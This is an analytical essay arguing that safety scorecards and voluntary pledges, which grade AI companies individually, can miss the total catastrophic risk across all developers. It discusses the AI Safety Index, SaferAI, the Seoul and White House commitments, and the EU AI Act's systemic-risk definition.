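# Why grading AI companies one at a time can miss catastrophic risk from the system as a whole

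## Company grades and system-level risk: the basic ideas

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are at or not far behind the same level. Since 2023, outside researchers have published grades comparing how seriously such companies take safety. Each grade covers only one company, so even if every company earned a good grade, AI as a whole could still be becoming more likely to cause a catastrophe.

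### Developers, frameworks and scorecards

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Many leading developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. This lets the developers watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall published weights, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that people can run the model where no one is monitoring them. It also credits open weights with large benefits for research and commerce, particularly for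 people with few resources.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will then apply. The central promise is that the developer will have certain protections in place if a model crosses a stated threshold, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. A strict framework also commits the developer to pause if it cannot provide those protections. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

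Outsiders began grading AI companies because nobody had compared the companies' promises. In late October 2023, days before the first international AI safety summit, the British government published 42 best practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies on the same day at its request. Soon afterwards, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues graded the policies against the list, giving each company zero, one or two points per practice. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the available points, and Meta lowest, with 48%. The reviewers hoped that a public comparison would encourage companies to make firmer commitments and start a "race to the top".

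A published set of grades like this is a scorecard. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2024), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade six companies. The Institute wanted to help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty claims. Yoshua Bengio, one of the graders, called such evaluations an essential step in holding companies to their commitments.

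Stelling and colleagues add a practical argument, which may be the best one for scorecards. When one company adopts a measure, its rivals can no longer say that the measure is impractical. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could have improved a good deal without inventing new measures.

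All three exercises measure what companies do or, in the case of the frameworks, what they have committed in writing to do, and none measures the probability of a catastrophe.

### Total risk and added risk

System-level risk is the chance of catastrophe from all developers, models, users and defences taken together. The definition includes defences because the same model is less dangerous in a world that has patched its software and screens orders for synthetic DNA. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population.

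"System-level risk" is easy to confuse with "systemic risk", which already has several meanings. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for harms from widespread deployment across society. The European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to the Act's usage. The term comes from the study of banking crises, where a standard definition refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They argue that a definition tied to the capabilities of single models loses the concept's original purpose.

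A second distinction is between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk that a model or an industry poses. Marginal risk is the risk that one model or one decision adds to a stated baseline, such as the models rivals already sell. Marginal risk is often the sensible measure for a single decision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that releasing an open-weight model adds little risk if the model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also warns that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm the model could do later.

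Marginal risk becomes a problem when every developer uses it and the baseline moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, measured against the best model already on the market, and that each developer considers this acceptable. After twenty releases, the yearly chance has risen by four points, an increase that no developer approved or was asked to approve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk climbs across the industry without anyone detecting it, and notes that developers do not share a baseline.

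Comparing a model's risk with a baseline of rivals' products can also hide a risk that is there from the start. Suppose two companies each sell a model that can help a novice build a weapon. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, because the other company's model would still be on sale. Each model's marginal risk is therefore close to zero, but the absolute risk is considerable and would fall only if both companies withdrew their models.

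### Accident, misuse and structure

The best-known account of why looking at companies one at a time misses some risks is *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, such as by faking a video or automating fraud. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this sorting left out structure, meaning the ways a technology changes decision-makers' incentives and surroundings so that competent, well-meaning people make more dangerous decisions.

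Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their part in the war.

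For grading, accidents and misuse differ from structural risk in how much one person could have changed the outcome. An accident usually involves an engineer who could have been more careful, and misuse involves a culprit whom someone could have stopped or deterred. If that person had acted differently, the harm would have been much less likely, which is a large part of what people mean by fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective starts from the opposite assumption, that in many situations the level of risk stays about the same after any one agent changes course. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

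The categories overlap. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. One can blame the engineers, and a grader who inspected Uber's practices might well have caught the problem, but the pressure would have remained at Uber and its competitors.

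System-level risk includes structural risk, along with every accident and every misuse. The distinction matters because total risk can rise while every company's conduct improves, even without a structural cause.

### Good conduct and the total

The central claim is that good conduct by each company does not imply low total risk, so good grades for every company are not enough to show that the total is low. This does not mean that the total is high or that bad conduct is harmless.

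Simple arithmetic is enough to establish it. Suppose there are n developers and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular developer gets through the year safely is 1 - p. The chance that all of them do is (1 - p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 - (1 - p)^n.

If ten developers each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is 9.6%. If every developer halves its risk to 0.5% but the number of developers grows to thirty, the total rises to 14.0%. Each of the thirty is twice as safe as each of the original ten and would deserve a better grade, yet the world is in more danger. To keep the total at 9.6%, each of the thirty would have to reduce its risk to about 0.33%.

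These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The formula also treats p as fixed, but the number of competitors may affect how carefully each one behaves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which labs adjust their behaviour as the number of competitors changes. In this model, if each added lab brings a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases.

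Independence is the assumption less likely to hold. Developers train on similar data, use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so one undiscovered flaw could be present in all their models. Hacker and colleagues describe two forms of shared failure. Many institutions can rely on a single model, so that one error reaches them all, or separate models can fail together because their developers built them alike. The table shows how much a shared cause changes the result. In the "half shared" column, half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw common to all of them and half from its own mistakes.

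| Developers | Yearly risk of each | Total if independent | Total if half shared | Total if wholly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 1% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

If half the risk is shared, moving from ten developers at 1% to thirty at 0.5% still raises the total risk, from 5.4% to 7.5%. But if all of it is shared, thirty developers pose the same total risk as one, so halving each developer's risk halves the total. Anyone who uses the many-developers example as an argument should acknowledge this exception.

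A shared cause makes bad years rarer, but this is not good news on balance, because more developers fail in each one. The average number of developers that fail in a year is the same in every column of a given row. For thirty developers at 0.5%, it is 0.15. If failures are independent, usually only one developer fails at a time, and the other twenty-nine are still working normally and may be able to help contain the damage. All thirty fail together when the cause is wholly shared. The chance of at least one failure does not reflect this difference in severity.

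The table also helps with a dispute about how far the criticism of scorecards goes. The strong version of the criticism is that grades are useless because the total would be much the same whatever any graded company did. The moderate version is that grades track something that matters but are incomplete, because the total also depends on other things.

The strong version is inconsistent with the arithmetic. With thirty independent developers, the total risk is 26.0% when each carries a 1% risk and 14.0% when each carries 0.5%. Scorecards would be well worth having if they could bring about even part of that improvement. The strong version is right that one company can do little alone. If one of the thirty developers halves its risk, the total falls only from 26.0% to 25.7%, and it may fall by less if less careful rivals take over the customers that developer turns away. For the strong version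 to hold in general, rivals would have to cancel out every improvement in this way, including improvements that prevent accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not go so far. They think it appropriate to work on single companies for some problems, such as accidental bias in an algorithm, but say that unilateral action cannot address many other significant risks.

The moderate version is easier to defend, though arguably too easy. The Future of Life Institute presents its index, most recently the *AI Safety Index* (2026), as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, which is a description of their conduct. It would be a reader, an investor or a legislator who made the mistake, by concluding from rising grades that the danger had fallen. The seriousness of that mistake depends on how large the rest of the total risk is and whether it is growing.

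System-level risk could grow in three main ways. Competition can raise p, because a developer that fears losing its lead has reason to test for less time and release sooner than it would alone. The spread of capabilities raises n, because imitation and open-weight release give many more actors abilities that only a few companies once controlled. The formula doesn't cover the third way, mass adoption, in which people and institutions could come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any one developer causing a catastrophe.

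## The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute released the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It is probably the broadest scorecard, so if company grades can reflect competition, the spread of capabilities or mass adoption, this index should show it. It contains a few signs of them, mostly in the reviewers' comments, while the grades themselves describe each of nine companies separately.

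### How a company gets its grade

The nine companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on each company for 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Each indicator is a fairly narrow topic, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, or whether outsiders can read its whistleblowing policy.

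Most of the evidence came from public documents, including the system cards in which developers describe how they tested a new model. The Institute also sent every company a survey in April 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and arranged it in grading sheets, with an entry for each company under each indicator. The entries vary widely in detail. Under tests for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's entry describes five sets of evaluations, including one in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model, while the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral consist of the words "Not Mentioned".

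Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they saw fit. A short written scale defined each letter. For safety frameworks, an A required clear thresholds and strong accountability, and an F meant the company had no credible framework. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

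Existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, counts for one sixth of the overall grade, the same as information sharing. Anthropic got a D+ in existential safety. If the reviewers had given it a zero instead and changed nothing else, its overall score would have dropped from 2.66 to about 2.4, which is still a C+.

### The results

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
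|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | none | F |

One passage of the report gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four did worse this time and only Meta did better. This is weak evidence that conduct got worse, because the reviewers considered two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and may expect more of companies as models become more capable.

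The companies' grades were lowest for existential safety. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling very capable systems, and graded them above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. The Institute counted papers relevant to extreme risks published since 2023 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

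The same domain contains the index's only direct request for a probability. The grading sheet has a column for each company's "quantitative safety plan", meaning numerical bounds on the chance that its methods of control fail. The Institute reports finding no such plan for any of the nine companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, asking for proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, which he describes as the requirement for nuclear reactors. He says companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

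Numbers of that kind would be a large improvement. But even if every graded company had one, they would not give the total risk, because they would leave out ungraded developers and any flaw that the companies' models share.

### What the indicators register

Some of the 37 indicators describe conduct inside the company, some the behaviour of its models, and some its dealings with governments, researchers and other outsiders. A few could go in more than one of these groups (published safety research is both internal work and a service to others), so the counts below are approximate.

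| What the indicator registers | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct inside the company | 22 | Testing before release, safety framework, whistleblowing policy, legal structure |
| Outcomes of its models | 5 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, record of serious incidents |
| Dealings with others | 10 | Lobbying, signed pledges, incident reports to governments, support for outside research, military work |

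The conduct indicators are the strongest part of the index, because they cover things a company can fix by itself. The reviewers concluded that no company had run a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do harm, for the flagship model under review. Another gap concerns models that a company's staff use before anyone else does. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A company with a dangerous model could therefore have an accident before outsiders had finished testing it.

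The outcome indicators show how company grades can miss a risk even when the index reports the relevant data. HarmBench, one of the benchmarks, tests whether people can get a model to produce harmful answers. On a scale where 1 is best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen both scored 0.99, DeepSeek's V4 scored 0.68 and Mistral's Large 3 scored 0.47. Someone who can't get a harmful answer from GPT-5.5 can try one of the others, so the risk of misuse depends most on the lowest safeguard score among the models capable enough to do the harm. The appendix includes that score, but Mistral's result doesn't lower OpenAI's grade, and nothing in the index combines the two.

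Some of the third group comes close to system-level risk. Political spending does, for example, because whether a law passes affects every developer. The Institute notes that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports rules on AI. It also notes that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped found a group that has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome regulation, including mandatory safety testing before release. (OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups.) In the long run, this spending could affect the danger more than anything in either company's safety framework. But policy engagement is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If a reviewer weighed the ten equally, it would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade.

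The pledges are less informative. The index records whether a company signed commitments such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies with no safety framework of their own got slightly better framework grades for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

None of the 37 indicators measures the number of developers, how far capabilities have spread, or the pace of the race, though each of the three has an indicator that comes close to measuring it.

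The number of developers appears only as the number of columns in the table. The Institute publishes no grade for the industry, and an average of the company scores would be a poor substitute. The nine scores average 1.27. If a tenth company exactly as careful as Anthropic entered the race and the others behaved as before, the average would rise to 1.41 even though the world would have one more source of danger.

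The index's closest measure of the spread of capabilities is an indicator on whether users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have published the weights of their best models, which counts against them on this indicator. But the same releases count in their favour under support for outside safety research, because they give researchers "de facto deep access". Mistral complained, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises open models, but it also rewards them. Neither indicator measures how many people run the weights, what they use them for, or how soon an open model catches up with a closed one.

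The report discusses the pace of the race at length. Its introduction describes Mythos, an Anthropic system that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. In the grading sheet on existential safety, the Institute's staff wrote that Anthropic has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". Reviewers were free to mark the company down for this, and several comments suggest that they disliked it. Anthropic still came first overall and tied for the best letter grade in existential safety. That result makes sense if the grades measure how careful each company is compared with the others, but it would be very strange if they measured how little each company adds to the danger.

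### Who gets a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose companies using the 11 April 2026 ranking of models from Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research. The list has grown from six companies in the first edition.

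The index still leaves out many developers. It does not grade Moonshot, a Chinese company whose open-weight models are among the strongest available, or Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42, although those last three have all published safety frameworks. It also omits the many smaller firms that modify open-weight models or rent out computers to run them.

Grading only the companies with the most capable models can miss dangerous ones, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks. Starting with the most capable models is still a sensible use of limited time, since nobody could grade everyone. Suppose a model can give real help with a biological weapon once it reaches a fixed level of capability. In the first year one company has a model at that level, and two years later fifteen do. A list of the top nine would include the one company in the first year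 but leave out six of the fifteen two years later. A company in fifteenth place might well have a better model than the leader had two years earlier, with fewer safeguards and nobody outside checking them.

Selection by rank also means that a company can leave the index by falling behind, which may suit a careless company. Its models would still be on sale, and any whose weights it had published would stay in circulation whatever the company did next.

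### The stated limits and the race to the bottom

The Institute acknowledges many of the index's limits. Companies decide what to disclose, so a low grade may reflect either bad practice or a lack of disclosure. The staff cannot verify companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful. They also cannot tell how well a company protects its model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish those details. This is a serious gap for system-level risk, because whoever steals a model gains its capabilities without the safeguards its developer built around it.

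The Institute also calls its benchmark results a floor and lists harms they do not capture, including concentration of power and the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves. These harms are effects of mass adoption, and the report accurately describes them as hard to attribute to any company. A company scorecard will therefore have trouble capturing them however much its methods improve.

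Some less-discussed limitations concern the index's neutrality. Axios pointed out that the Institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk and that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. On one of the 37 indicators, companies get credit for answering the Institute's own survey. On another, they get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the Institute promotes, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. These two indicators probably changed no company's letter grade, but a reader who doubts the panel's neutrality could reasonably object to them.

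The reviewers did notice that the companies affect one another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, in some cases by making their restraint depend on what rivals do. The panel thought this had damaged safety frameworks generally. Reviewers summarised the developers' new position as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", and the Institute warned that it encourages a collective race to the bottom. In a comment published with the index, Russell said "the capabilities race has become more extreme".

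This is a diagnosis of the industry, but the index can record it only in the grades of individual companies. Each company with such a clause loses some marks for its framework. The recommendations also address companies separately, advising Anthropic and Google DeepMind each to reverse its own change. If the clauses are a response to competition, as the companies say, then following this advice would require each company to act before its competitors do. The panel says that a pledge to pause should hold whatever competitors do, and that it should be backed by outside verification and a minimum standard for everyone. The verification and minimum standard are a proposal for governments, and no company could earn a better grade by carrying them out alone.

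### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Other scorecards use different methods but have much the same blind spot. SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the study of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, rates only the companies' written safety frameworks. It gives every company a percentage on each criterion, and the criteria have fixed weights. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means that the framework does not mention a principle, and 100% means exemplary practice. For all 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI publishes the score, the passage behind it, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. Readers who disagree with a score can see exactly where they disagree, which isn't possible with the Future of Life Institute's confidential individual grades.

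The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company can score well on promises it doesn't keep, or badly because it never wrote down what it does. The median score was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues identified the problem of the moving baseline and found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. They also argue that a stated limit on acceptable risk would help, because outsiders could see when a company relaxed it. SaferAI checks each framework for such a limit. But twelve companies could each set a limit without anyone adding the twelve together.

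AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covered a wider range of practices than SaferAI does. Critics objected early on that it rated a company's activities but ignored its role in the wider ecosystem, such as whether it was speeding up its rivals. That objection applies almost as strongly to the Future of Life Institute's index. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so its ratings don't reflect changes at the companies since then.

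These projects also use one another's work. The Future of Life Institute took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI, used SaferAI's evidence but had its own panel do the scoring, and based its count of safety papers on Stein-Perlman's list. This saves effort and makes the results easier to compare. It also makes agreement between the scorecards weaker confirmation than it looks, because a topic that one overlooked may be missing from the others for the same reason.

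### Can grades start a race to the top?

The best defence of the index is that few companies set the frontier. New dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the only protections at that point are the ones those companies chose. When there are few developers, better conduct by each can greatly reduce the total risk. If three developers each carry an independent 1% yearly risk, the total is 3.0%, and halving each one's risk lowers it to 1.5%. The benefit is larger if other developers copy the leaders' safeguards as well as their models.

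This argument is good as long as only the leaders have the dangerous capabilities. It weakens as other companies reach the same level, particularly those that publish their weights, and readers cannot tell from the index how far these companies have caught up.

The index has also been useful for exposing broken promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Z.ai and Mistral both signed commitments that included publishing a safety framework. Two years later neither had done so, and the index shows this in a table alongside the companies that had. The index also tracks how the wording of policies changes between versions, which few customers or legislators would do themselves. One version of Google DeepMind's framework committed the company to pausing development in certain circumstances. A later version described a pause only as a possible response, and the one after that didn't mention pausing.

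It is harder to establish whether exposure changes companies' behaviour. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. There is little evidence that the index itself has this effect. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now take part, after little interest at first. But Tegmark has a stake in the index's success, and companies can fill in a survey without changing their practices. Participation has levelled off. Five of eight companies answered in the winter of 2025, according to Cumming, and five of nine in 2026, when xAI did not reply for the first time since the first edition.

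Whistleblowing policies are a better candidate. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and had done so only after media reports. A campaign called *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cited the index when it asked the other companies to do the same. By June 2026, Anthropic also had a public policy, which covered breaches of its responsible scaling policy. This sequence is consistent with the index having helped, perhaps by giving campaigners something to quote. But the press and the campaign also put pressure on companies, and there is no evidence of which of the three, if any, Anthropic was responding to. Google DeepMind and Meta came under the same pressure and have not published their full policies.

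Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is the other obvious case. In April 2026 it published a fuller framework, with more detail on how it identifies risks and a new section on loss of control. The same revision replaced an instruction to stop development at the most dangerous level with one to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's grade therefore rose in the same edition that recorded the loss of its firmest commitment. It is not clear that Meta was trying to please the graders. It had new leadership for its AI work, and five of the nine companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

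## Voluntary pledges and the laws that followed

Many of the promises on which scorecards grade AI companies began as pledges to governments. The White House collected one set in 2023, and Britain and South Korea collected another in 2024. The European Union and California have since made much of the same content compulsory. Both sets of pledges and both laws assign duties to individual companies. This suits harms that one company could have prevented, but it leaves no one responsible for part of the total risk.

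### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have people try to make their models misbehave before release (red-teaming), to share information about dangers with one another and governments, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report what each new model can and cannot do. The other four commitments were to reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, study harms such as bias, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Neither xAI, Mistral nor any Chinese company signed.

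Two limits in the wording matter for total risk. First, commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which then meant systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that caught up with GPT-4 without passing it had not committed to red-teaming its model. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Second, the promise about theft covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a company could protect a model's weights until release and then publish them for anyone to download without breaking its promise.

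Sixteen companies accepted a more demanding set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a model's risk would be "intolerable" and explain how the company will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company agreed not to develop or deploy the model. That promise has no exception for cases where rivals go ahead, although several signatories have since added one to their own policies.

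Each company chooses its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but two companies could choose very different thresholds and both comply.

The Seoul list included Mistral, xAI and G42, but only one Chinese developer, Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that closely resembled the Seoul text, in places word for word. The pledge included a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which matters because several Chinese developers publish their weights. But Singer notes that the Seoul text concentrates on red lines and what a company will do if it reaches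 one, while the Chinese pledge gives more space to the security of data and infrastructure.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul list in February 2025 along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, as MLex (2025) reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on it that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

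By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The eight missing companies were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories. Some of these were far from the frontier, so their failure to publish probably did little harm. Even checking whether a company has published a framework can produce different answers. The Future of Life Institute recorded a published framework for Z.ai in November 2025, METR did not list one a month later, and the Institute found none in its 2026 index.

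### How well they kept their word

The earliest comparison of companies' policies, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. Fifteen researchers helped score the policies against Britain's 2023 list of best practices, and at least two people checked every score. Anthropic ranked first, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft at 75%, OpenAI at 74%, Amazon at 58%, and Meta in last place. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy by then. No company met the practice of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. Meta lost many of its points on securing weights and monitoring misuse, both of which are hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights.

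That review compared policies with a government's advice, which the companies had never promised to follow. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later checked companies against their own promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all sixteen signatories. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

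The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with a government. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they have commercial reasons to advertise.

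As with the AI Safety Index, a low score may only mean that a company disclosed little. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. Some high scores are also uninformative. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies without models that generate them passed automatically.

It is also unclear how much the pledges changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the early signers were already relatively careful, and the pledge may have done little to make them so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be more specific and require companies to report what they did, including what they would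 not have done without the pledge.

### What full compliance would leave out

If every company had scored 100%, the improvement would have been real, especially for weight security. Better information sharing could help even more widely, since a flaw that one company finds may also exist in its competitors' models. Information sharing is the part of the pledges that comes closest to treating the developers as a group, but only seven of the sixteen signatories got credit for belonging to a forum that actually shared information about risks.

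Even if every signatory complied fully, the pledges would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which signed neither the White House nor the Seoul text. The pledges also would not limit how many companies build dangerous models or how quickly they release them. A developer could comply while releasing a thoroughly tested model every month, which would leave everyone else little time to prepare defences.

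Another problem with the Seoul thresholds is that they apply to one model or system at a time. If all twenty signatories decided that a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe from each company was just tolerable, and each operated at that limit, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%, assuming the risks are independent. Every company would have kept its promise, so a government that would never have accepted 9.5% could not cite a broken pledge.

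The pledges also do not deal with what happens when millions of people and institutions rely on AI. Companies promised to research societal risks, but a supplier's research cannot settle how far a country should hand its decisions over to machines. Voluntary pledges were arguably never meant to do all this, since the White House described them as a first step towards binding law.

### How European law defines systemic risk

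The EU's AI Act applies to every company that places a covered model on the European market, whether or not it has signed a voluntary pledge. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many users it has. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. In practice, each developer assesses the risks that its own models create, even though Article 55 of the Act refers to risks "at Union level", which sounds like a duty to look at the whole system.

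The definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from the model to the products and services that others build on it. Hacker and colleagues focus on the word "specific". If it referred to a broad type of danger, such as help with cyberattacks, almost nothing would qualify, because older models pose the same types of danger. They conclude that the most plausible reading concerns the level of risk, so that a danger counts as systemic if the most advanced models make it considerably greater than less advanced models do.

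Under this reading, the legal definition tests marginal risk, with older and weaker models as the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model gives a malicious novice a 10% chance of making a biological weapon. If ordinary models give him a 1% chance, the best model poses a systemic risk. If ordinary models improve until they give him a 9% chance, the best model adds only one percentage point, and its risk may no longer be systemic in the legal sense. Yet the world would be more dangerous, because many more models could help him. Hacker and colleagues describe the related problem of a moving target, in which a model loses its classification when better ones appear, although neither the model nor its uses have changed.

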